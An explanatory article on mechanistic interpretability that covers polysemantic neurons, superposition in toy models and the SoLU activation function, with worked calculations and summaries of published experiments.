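# Finding a model's most important features with SoLU activations and sparse autoencoders

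## Neurons, features and what makes a feature important

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but working out what they represent is much harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to do this by studying the parts inside a model. The obvious part to start with is the single neuron. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a strong response doesn't show which of them the model has detected. Researchers have tried to solve this either by building models whose neurons are easier to interpret or by separating what the neurons mix together afterwards.

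### What a neuron adds to the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Both layers read from the residual stream and add their output to it. According to Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters and are mainly responsible for detecting what is in the text.

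An MLP layer works in two steps. Each neuron first compares the incoming vector x with its own input weights kᵢ and passes the result through an activation function f. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number aᵢ is the neuron's activation. Each neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector vᵢ, and the layer adds everything up. Without the constant bias terms:

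aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

new x = x + MLP(x)

Each neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this form to study GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The twelve-layer version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, for a total of 36,864 output vectors. The model uses one matrix to turn its final residual stream into word scores, and applying that matrix to an output vector shows which words the vector promotes. One vector in GPT-2 gives high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Most vectors are harder to interpret. When graduate students read the top thirty words for each of 120 vectors, they could match 37% of the words to some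 concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

Many newer models use gated MLP layers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that each neuron in these layers has two vectors of input weights, and that its activation is the product of what the two compute. When this activation is negative, the neuron pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to its output vector. The layer's output is still a sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, so setting one activation to zero, which researchers call ablation, removes exactly one term, aᵢvᵢ. If each term had a single meaning, we could interpret a model by reading the terms one by one.

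### Features, and neurons that mix them

Researchers hope to find a feature behind a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "a quotation is still open", but more exact definitions vary. Gurnee and colleagues count only properties that most people would recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought that definition too narrow, since a network may pick up a real regularity that nobody understands yet. Their example is a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might have discovered. They preferred to call something a feature if a large enough network would reliably give it a neuron of its own, and admitted that this is slightly circular. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds a causal test: strengthening or suppressing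 the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. The choice of definition affects what a method can be said to miss, because a pattern that nobody can name does not count as missing if features must be recognisable to people.

A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found plausible cases in the middle layers of the Pythia language models, including neurons that seem to respond only to Python code, though they thought existing methods could not show this conclusively. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. In the standard example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common element,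 such as a shared shape.

Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Language models seem to have many polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study by Geva and others in which the neurons of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

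### Why features might line up with neurons, and why they might not

A layer's activations form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of the vector space. A feature could in principle correspond to any direction in that space, so we need a reason to expect it to align with an axis.

There is hardly any reason for features to align with the axes of the residual stream. If we rotated all its vectors and applied the opposite rotation to the weights that read them, the coordinates would change but the model would give the same answers, normalisation steps aside. An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each axis separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer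 computes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Placing a feature on one of these axes can help the model because the activation function can then switch that feature on and off without disturbing others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Softmax Linear Units* that this makes alignment plausible but does not guarantee it.

The leading explanation for why alignment fails is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane is enough to show how that could work. It has two axes, so it has room for two directions at right angles. Suppose a model needs three features, and gives them three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

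d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The −0.5 readings, which equal the cosine of 120 degrees, are interference, meaning false readings caused by the overlap. A ReLU after the reading sets them to zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two features are read at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

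So the scheme causes few errors if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others. When one occurs, the chance that at least one of the other two is also present is about 2%. The model can therefore represent a third feature while making errors on only those few tokens. Elhage and colleagues give this equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in a plane. The benefit is much greater in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions. Only n directions can be at exact right angles in n dimensions, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

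The triangle also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two axes are two neurons, the first neuron takes part in all three features and the second in two of them. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer uses superposition, because a layer with no more features than neurons might still place those features at an angle to the axes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that this can arise in training, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. That seems right, since the triangle shows that superposition can be useful but not that it explains most of the polysemantic neurons people have found.

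When feature directions overlap, studying neurons one at a time may miss an important feature. A neuron-aligned feature is carried mainly by a single neuron. A spread-out feature is carried by many neurons that vary together, each with an activation far below the largest values it reaches. For example, one feature might set a single neuron to 1, while another sets a hundred neurons to 0.1 each. Their activation vectors have the same length, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If every neuron's output vector has length 1 and the hundred point roughly the same way, the spread-out feature moves the residual stream about ten times as far. Yet someone who studies neurons by their top examples, the passages on which each is most active, could check all hundred without noticing the feature.

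### Layer normalisation

Whether small activations stay small depends on another component. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to make training faster and more stable. It takes a vector, subtracts the mean μ of its components and divides by their standard deviation σ:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

It then multiplies each component by one constant learned in training and adds another. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that before this last step, a vector of d components always has length √d. For example, (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1), because normalization keeps the pattern of the components but removes their overall size.

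There are two exceptions. A vector whose components are all equal becomes zero, because subtracting the mean leaves nothing. And implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a tiny vector does not return to full length. Otherwise, LayerNorm can restore a faint pattern over many neurons to the size of a strong one. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to a layer, and some also normalise the neurons' activations. The Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and so preserves a vector whose components are all equal.

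### Three meanings of "important"

When researchers call a feature important, they can mean at least three things: that it fires strongly, that the model uses it often, or that the model's predictions get worse without it. They usually measure prediction quality by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens.

An invented model with three features shows how much these can differ. One marks base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. Another marks ordinary English prose, and the third marks an open quotation.

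| Feature | Typical activation when present | Share of tokens | Rise in loss where present, if removed | Rise in loss over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 text | 20 | 0.001% | 3 | 0.00003 |
| English prose | 0.5 | 60% | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Open quotation | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The base64 feature is the strongest, the English prose feature is the most frequent, and the open quotation feature has the largest effect on overall loss. The effect on loss also depends on whether it is measured only where a feature occurs or averaged over all text. Removing the base64 feature makes the correct token about twenty times less probable where base64 occurs, but barely changes the average loss. For someone worried about a rare behaviour, the fourth column is therefore more useful than the last.

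Strength is the weakest guide of the three, because activations have no fixed scale. In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output vector by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the model's behaviour. Geva and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking neurons by the size of the activation times the length of the output vector. This is better, but the next layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so a contribution of a given length still has less effect when the residual stream vector is longer. Gupta and colleagues measured seven models and found that this vector tends to grow from layer to layer.

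"Important" without qualification here refers to the rise in loss, the measure closest to what training optimizes. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ablating a polysemantic neuron removes its contribution to every feature it serves. The resulting damage therefore can't be attributed to any one of those features. If a feature is spread across a hundred neurons, ablating one may do almost no damage, even if ablating all hundred would do a lot. Researchers don't need this measurement in toy models because they assign each feature an importance, as a weight on the error, and set its frequency separately.

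### Two ways out

In 2020, Olah and colleagues named two remedies for polysemantic neurons, which were to train networks that do not form them or to "unfold" a finished network into pure features. The main early attempt at the first was SoLU, an activation function designed to concentrate features on single neurons. Its inventors expected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than undoing it later. The main tool for decomposing a finished model is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active units out of many. Changing the model means training a new one, which may perform worse. Decomposition works on models people already use, but it reproduces their activations only approximately.

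Every study that uses SoLU activations or sparse autoencoders raises two questions. The first is which features the method reveals and in what sense they are important. The second is what the method may miss because the activations are weak and spread over many neurons.

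## Toy models: which features get a neuron of their own

Researchers don't have a full list of the features in a real language model, so they can't check what a method has missed. In a toy model, which is a tiny network trained on artificial data, they decide in advance what the features are, how often each one occurs and how important it is. They can then see directly which features get their own neuron.

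### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a long list of numbers into a short one and then rebuild it. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W turns x into a vector h with only m components, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed turns h back into n numbers:

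h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The loss adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, after multiplying each by a fixed importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important ones in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A larger network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. In this network, the less important features started sharing dimensions first, and the most important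 ones did so only at higher sparsity.

The case of two features and one dimension is small enough to work out by hand. Let each feature be present with probability p, and let their importances be 1 and I. One option is to represent the first feature and drop the second. The network's best output for the second is then its average value, p/2, which gives an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The other option is to store the two in opposite directions, with outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. If both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that error is 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

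Dropping a feature therefore increases the loss roughly in proportion to p, while sharing a neuron increases it in proportion to p², so sharing is better once features are rare enough. For two equally important features, this happens when p falls below 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p must fall below 0.16, because sharing can also interfere with the more important feature.

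Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found sharp changes between these arrangements, much as the calculation predicts. But the calculation compares only a few candidate arrangements. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to an exact solution by Tom McGrath of DeepMind that includes another arrangement, in which two features that are both common and important can end up pointing the same way.

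### Dividing up the dimensions

A more general account comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the equilateral triangle in the previous section has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, so the features share a limited amount.

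If moving a little capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss, the current allocation isn't the best one. So in the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature with partial capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if each small increase in its capacity, all the way up to 1, lowers the loss by at least that much, and it gets no capacity if even the first small increase would lower the loss by less.

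To put numbers on this, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss then depends on one more property of the data, the kurtosis k, which is the average of xᵢ⁴ and gets larger as features get rarer. If a feature's values are spread evenly around zero when it is present, k = 1.8/p. From their equations, the loss saved per unit of extra capacity is

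2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

For features present one time in five, k is 9 and this simplifies to 32vᵢ² / (1 + 3Cᵢ)². Now take two dimensions and four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.1:

| Feature | Importance | Value of extra capacity at C = 0 | Value at C = 1 | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 512 | 32 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 32 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 32 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0 |

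Feature A gets a whole dimension, because even its last bit of capacity reduces the loss as much as the first bit given to B or C. B and C split the other dimension. At half a dimension each, extra capacity for either one would reduce the loss at a rate of 5.12. For D, that rate never exceeds 0.32, so the network doesn't represent it. The total loss is 3.28, compared with 8.08 if B had a whole dimension and C and D had none.

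The split depends on diminishing returns, which occur in this network only when k is above 3. When features are present at least 60% of the time, k is 3 or less and sharing dimensions has no benefit, so the most important features get whole dimensions and the rest get none. When features are present only 2% of the time, A still gets a whole dimension, B and C get just under half of one each, and D gets about 0.03.

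Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold of 3 to other models, and even the most important features don't always get their own dimension. When Scherlis and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' network with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. I would therefore treat "important features get their own dimension" as a tendency whose strength depends on the architecture.

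### From a dimension to a neuron

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. The hidden vectors of both networks above can be rotated freely, like those of the residual stream, so the feature could be spread over every neuron.

Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, to give it a privileged basis. They used ten features and five neurons, made each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before, and kept the best of 1,000 trained networks at each setting. When features were present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features had a neuron each and the next three shared the remaining two neurons. At 12%, only one monosemantic neuron remained, and at 8% there were none.

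This network barely needed its hidden ReLU, so "Toy Models of Superposition" also trained one to compute absolute values, which requires a hidden ReLU. Doing this cleanly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With 100 features and 40 neurons, a few highly polysemantic neurons appeared when features were present 3% of the time, and they represented features of low importance. At 1%, more neurons were highly polysemantic, but those for the most important features still tended to be monosemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

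Many neurons in the intermediate range had one feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Someone looking only at its top examples would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues noted that this pattern resembles what researchers had already seen in real language models.

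### Clean neurons at no extra loss

In the work by Lecomte and others mentioned earlier, polysemantic neurons are an accident of training, not a result of the lack of room that has seemed to explain them so far. Shi and colleagues explain that random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and training may leave them there.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) measured how large such accidents can be in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their data had 512 features, each present one time in 64. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover them. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. For example, a neuron that responds at 0.9 to one feature, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.9.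 They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached practically the same loss with very different neurons, so a low loss doesn't show whether a network's neurons are readable. At low learning rates, most neurons were polysemantic, and many responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

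The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron silent until its input is fairly strong, which filters out the weak false signals caused by other features. In one trained network, these neurons did not respond to a feature until its strength reached about 0.4. To make use of this effect, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron fired, and let them shrink slowly toward zero until the neurons began to respond and learn. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a comparable loss.

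Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic ones. Networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, but better with more than 512, which was the number of features. This fits the capacity argument, since sharing neurons is useful only when they are scarce. But extra neurons take more computation, and when Jermyn and colleagues removed connections to save some of it, the loss rose substantially.

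Even the cleanest networks had 65 polysemantic neurons when the input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons added a small amount to each output, typically 9% to 16% of the feature's strength. So a feature with a neuron of its own can still have a minor part spread over dozens of others, and someone who inspected only the clean neuron would miss that part.

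It isn't clear how far the method extends. When the task was to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but producing them reliably took a negative starting bias and either a high learning rate or slower shrinking of the biases. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU activations, but those networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without a clear result.

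### Important to the loss, or important to people

These experiments give us a reason to expect that the clean neurons in a layer carry features that matter to the loss. Some indirect support comes from real models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond alike in separately trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many of these shared neurons, which were also more selective. The researchers explain this with the capacity argument that the most valuable features get clean neurons in every model, while the remaining features, which grow in number, are mixed differently in each. The pattern fits that explanation, but their theory assumes the ranking of features by importance.

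The reverse inference is also weaker, because a feature without a neuron may be just as important as a feature with one. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 features with identical importance and frequency. When the hidden vector was too short, the network still represented some features well and dropped others entirely. Since the features were interchangeable, chance determined which ones it dropped.

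The bigger problem is defining "important" for a language model, where nobody sets importance by hand. A feature's value to training is its effect on the overall loss, which depends partly on how often the feature occurs. Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by keeping all importances equal. The network tended to represent the most frequent features first and gave them more room. By the capacity argument, the rare base64 feature in the previous section's table would share a neuron or disappear before the open quotation feature did.

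Jermyn and colleagues saw a related effect when they made some features much rarer than others. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss levelled off. They suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones "may require cleaner directions". Cleaner directions for frequent features help reduce the loss, but the same is true of safety-critical features only if the training data or the loss gives them extra weight. A feature that marks an attempt to deceive the user, for example, might be active on one token in ten million. People would care about it a great deal, but in ordinary training it would rank near the bottom, among the features that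 share neurons or are not represented at all.

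## SoLU: an activation function that puts features on single neurons

Jermyn and colleagues got no clear result from SoLU (softmax linear unit) in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had designed it for real language models. *Softmax Linear Units* introduced it in June 2022.

SoLU was designed to have three properties, each of which should make it harder for features to share neurons. The first is lateral inhibition, which means that a strongly active neuron reduces the activations of the others in its layer. The second is that most activations are close to zero, and the third is that a neuron's output grows faster than its input. A fairly simple change to a standard activation function provides all three.

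### From GeLU to SoLU

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x), where sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1)

The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, and it sets the fraction of x that passes through. This fraction is 0.999 for x = 4 and 0.001 for x = −4. Each neuron's fraction depends only on that neuron's own input.

Since 1 equals exp(0), the sigmoid is also the share of exp(z) in the total of exp(z) and exp(0). The softmax function computes the same kind of share for any number of values. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all n neurons in the layer and dropped the factor of 1.7:

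SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Here xᵢ is neuron i's value before the activation function. The neurons' shares add up to 1, so when one neuron's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks.

In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), exp(4) is 54.60 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the four exponentials sum to 114.63. Each neuron at 4 has a 0.476 share of that sum, and each neuron at 1 has a 0.024 share. Multiplying the inputs by these shares gives about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). The large inputs were four times the small ones, but the large outputs are about 80 times the small ones. The extra factor of 20 is exp(4 − 1), so it depends on the difference between the inputs.

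| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

The other two inputs show what happens to a feature on one neuron and to a feature spread over several. In (4, 0, 0, 0), the active neuron has 54.60 / 57.60 = 0.948 of the total, so its output is 3.79. In (1, 1, 1, 1), every neuron has 1/4 of the total, so every output is 1/4. The second vector is only half as long as the first, so a fairer comparison is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, so the spread-out feature loses three-quarters of its strength, while the feature on a single neuron loses only about 5%.

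In a real layer, the total is split among thousands of neurons. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all the others have an input of 0, a neuron with an input of 4 gets a share of less than 2%. It needs an input of about 8 to get half. A feature therefore keeps its strength under SoLU only if its neuron's input is much larger than those of the other neurons in the layer.

SoLU also discourages two features from sharing a neuron if they ever occur together. In the four-neuron layer with the other inputs at 0, an input of 2 gives an output of 1.42, and an input of 4 gives 3.79. If two features each add 2 to the same neuron, the output is 3.79 when both are present, although their separate outputs add up to only 2.84. A later layer that adds up contributions would overestimate the features. As in the toy models, this matters less for features that rarely occur together.

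Barez and colleagues describe the overall effect as competition that encourages neurons to specialise. Which features get a neuron still depends on how they affect the loss during training, because the formula doesn't specify them.

### What SoLU costs

In early experiments, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models became worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues expected a drop like this if superposition is useful, because a layer can represent fewer features when they can't easily share neurons. The drop is circumstantial evidence that superposition is useful, though, since an activation function can hurt training for other reasons.

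They then added a LayerNorm after the activation function:

f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

They hoped that adding a LayerNorm would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it removed almost all of the penalty. They later suspected that part of the improvement came from the LayerNorm restoring spread-out features that SoLU had made small. When they interpret a neuron, they use its activation before this LayerNorm.

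To measure how much SoLU still hurt performance, they trained SoLU models and ordinary GeLU models at a range of sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They expressed each difference in loss as a ratio of effective sizes, so a SoLU model would score 2 if it reached the loss expected of an ordinary model with twice as many parameters. All the SoLU models scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. The losses were between 1.6 and 3, and in most cases the SoLU and GeLU models differed by no more than 0.01.

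The two kinds of model also did about equally well on most tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They took less than 1% longer to train. Elhage and colleagues had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so its best performance may be slightly higher. They wanted SoLU models to perform as well as ordinary ones because the largest models cost millions of dollars to train, and few companies would pay millions more to make up for a less efficient design.

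Models with the same loss can differ in what their layers represent. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. They trained a linear map between the two residual streams and kept everything else fixed. If the early layers supply the information the later layers use, the combined model should predict text well.

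Brown and colleagues used small models with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's residual stream into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They suggest that GeLU layers may represent more information that is useful for prediction, and that SoLU may in effect reduce a layer's capacity. Anthropic's largest model had thousands of times as many parameters, so it isn't clear whether the difference persists at that scale. But the experiment suggests that SoLU and GeLU models could differ in their features even when their losses are nearly equal.

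SoLU can reduce performance much more in other kinds of network. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU and a LayerNorm to small image classifiers. They treated a fall in accuracy as evidence of how much each design depends on superposition. They compared three types of building block, each with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a group of images.

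| Type of block | Fall in accuracy with batch normalisation | Fall in accuracy with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | Nearly 50% | 17% |
| MobileNeXt | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6% | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs rely on interference between features and that ConvNeXt hardly does. But they applied SoLU to the output of each block, just before adding it to the residual stream, whereas Elhage and colleagues applied SoLU to the hidden neurons inside each MLP layer. The results therefore don't contradict those for language models.

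SoLU doesn't separate features in every network. Hollard and colleagues measured the angles between feature maps, the grids of activations that an image classifier computes. Most of these maps pointed in clearly different directions in the ordinary MobileNetV3, but they became more alike with SoLU.

### How many neurons people could interpret

SoLU was mainly meant to make neurons easier to interpret, but interpretability is harder to measure than loss. Studying every neuron thoroughly would take far too long, since earlier researchers had needed two papers for a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image model. Elhage and colleagues therefore asked only whether a person could quickly find a plausible meaning for a neuron.

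For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron was strongly active. Shades of red showed how active it was on each token. The evaluator had one or two minutes to look for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

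The evaluators were some of the paper's authors. They saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from, so that they would not favour SoLU. They judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

In models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators found about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%. The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm scored roughly halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of the same size, so the LayerNorm may explain part of the gain.

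The result for the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample included 240 neurons of each kind across the four sizes, and a gap of 25 percentage points is more than five times the typical sampling error. But at 64 layers the counts were 25 and 20 neurons, a difference that could easily be chance. The halfway result is also a rough estimate, because it comes from a single sample of 60.

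Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. Its neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which people may not be able to recognise in a minute or two. The researchers also thought that something about very deep models, or how they train, might weaken SoLU's effect. If people only need more time to recognise the concepts, SoLU may still be useful in larger models. But if its effect does weaken, it will help least with the models people most want to understand.

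Two of the three evaluators found about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20% and 60%. In later conversations, the third evaluator seemed less willing to ignore small activations. This may have lowered their rating of ordinary neurons in particular, because SoLU shrinks small activations until they are hard to see.

SoLU does not always help. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) compared models with the same number of active parameters, trained on a database of 16 million chess games. The SoLU model got a lower interpretability score than a model similar to GPT-2 that used GeLU. Chess is a very different task from predicting ordinary text, but the result is a reason not to assume that SoLU makes neurons cleaner on every kind of data.

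*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* also reports highly polysemantic behaviour with SoLU. This is weaker evidence against SoLU because the toy network applied it to the outputs. Like the first toy models, the network had no activation function on its hidden layer to align features with neurons. The outputs also had to reproduce several independent values at once, which is difficult for a function that favours the largest value.

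The 660-neuron test itself has a more serious problem. Top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron that passed the test would usually be monosemantic in general. In a note added after publication, they said further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. They concluded that the test was probably a poor guide for comparing architectures.

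Some neurons in the toy models already activated strongly for one feature and weakly for a mixture of others. For example, a neuron's activation might reach 10 on text about music and 1 on thirty unrelated kinds of text. An evaluator would mark this neuron as interpretable, even if the other kinds of text were common enough to cause most of its activity. SoLU widens the gap between strong and weak activations, so evaluators could mark more neurons as interpretable even if the weak activations were as mixed as before.

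*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) had already described a related problem in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. A BERT neuron may seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. In a set of trivia questions, the texts that activated one neuron most strongly were about song lyrics. In Wikipedia they were about historical events, and in books they were about taking objects out of containers. Part of the reason is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English sentences. The feature that activates a neuron most strongly may be missing from a collection, and the top examples then all come from a weaker feature.

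A larger and more varied collection of text would help with the BERT problem, but it wouldn't solve the one Elhage and colleagues describe, because the music neuron's top examples would still all be about music.

The evaluators could also have misjudged the strong activations. They saw few passages in which the supposed feature was present but the neuron did not activate, so a neuron that seemed to respond to music might respond only to some kinds of music. The test does support the claim that more SoLU neurons have one recognisable feature behind their strongest activations, at least in models with up to 40 layers.

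### Features at different depths

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models more freely, without choosing neurons systematically or comparing them with neurons in ordinary models. However, they say they had been unable to find most of the features they found this way before they had SoLU.

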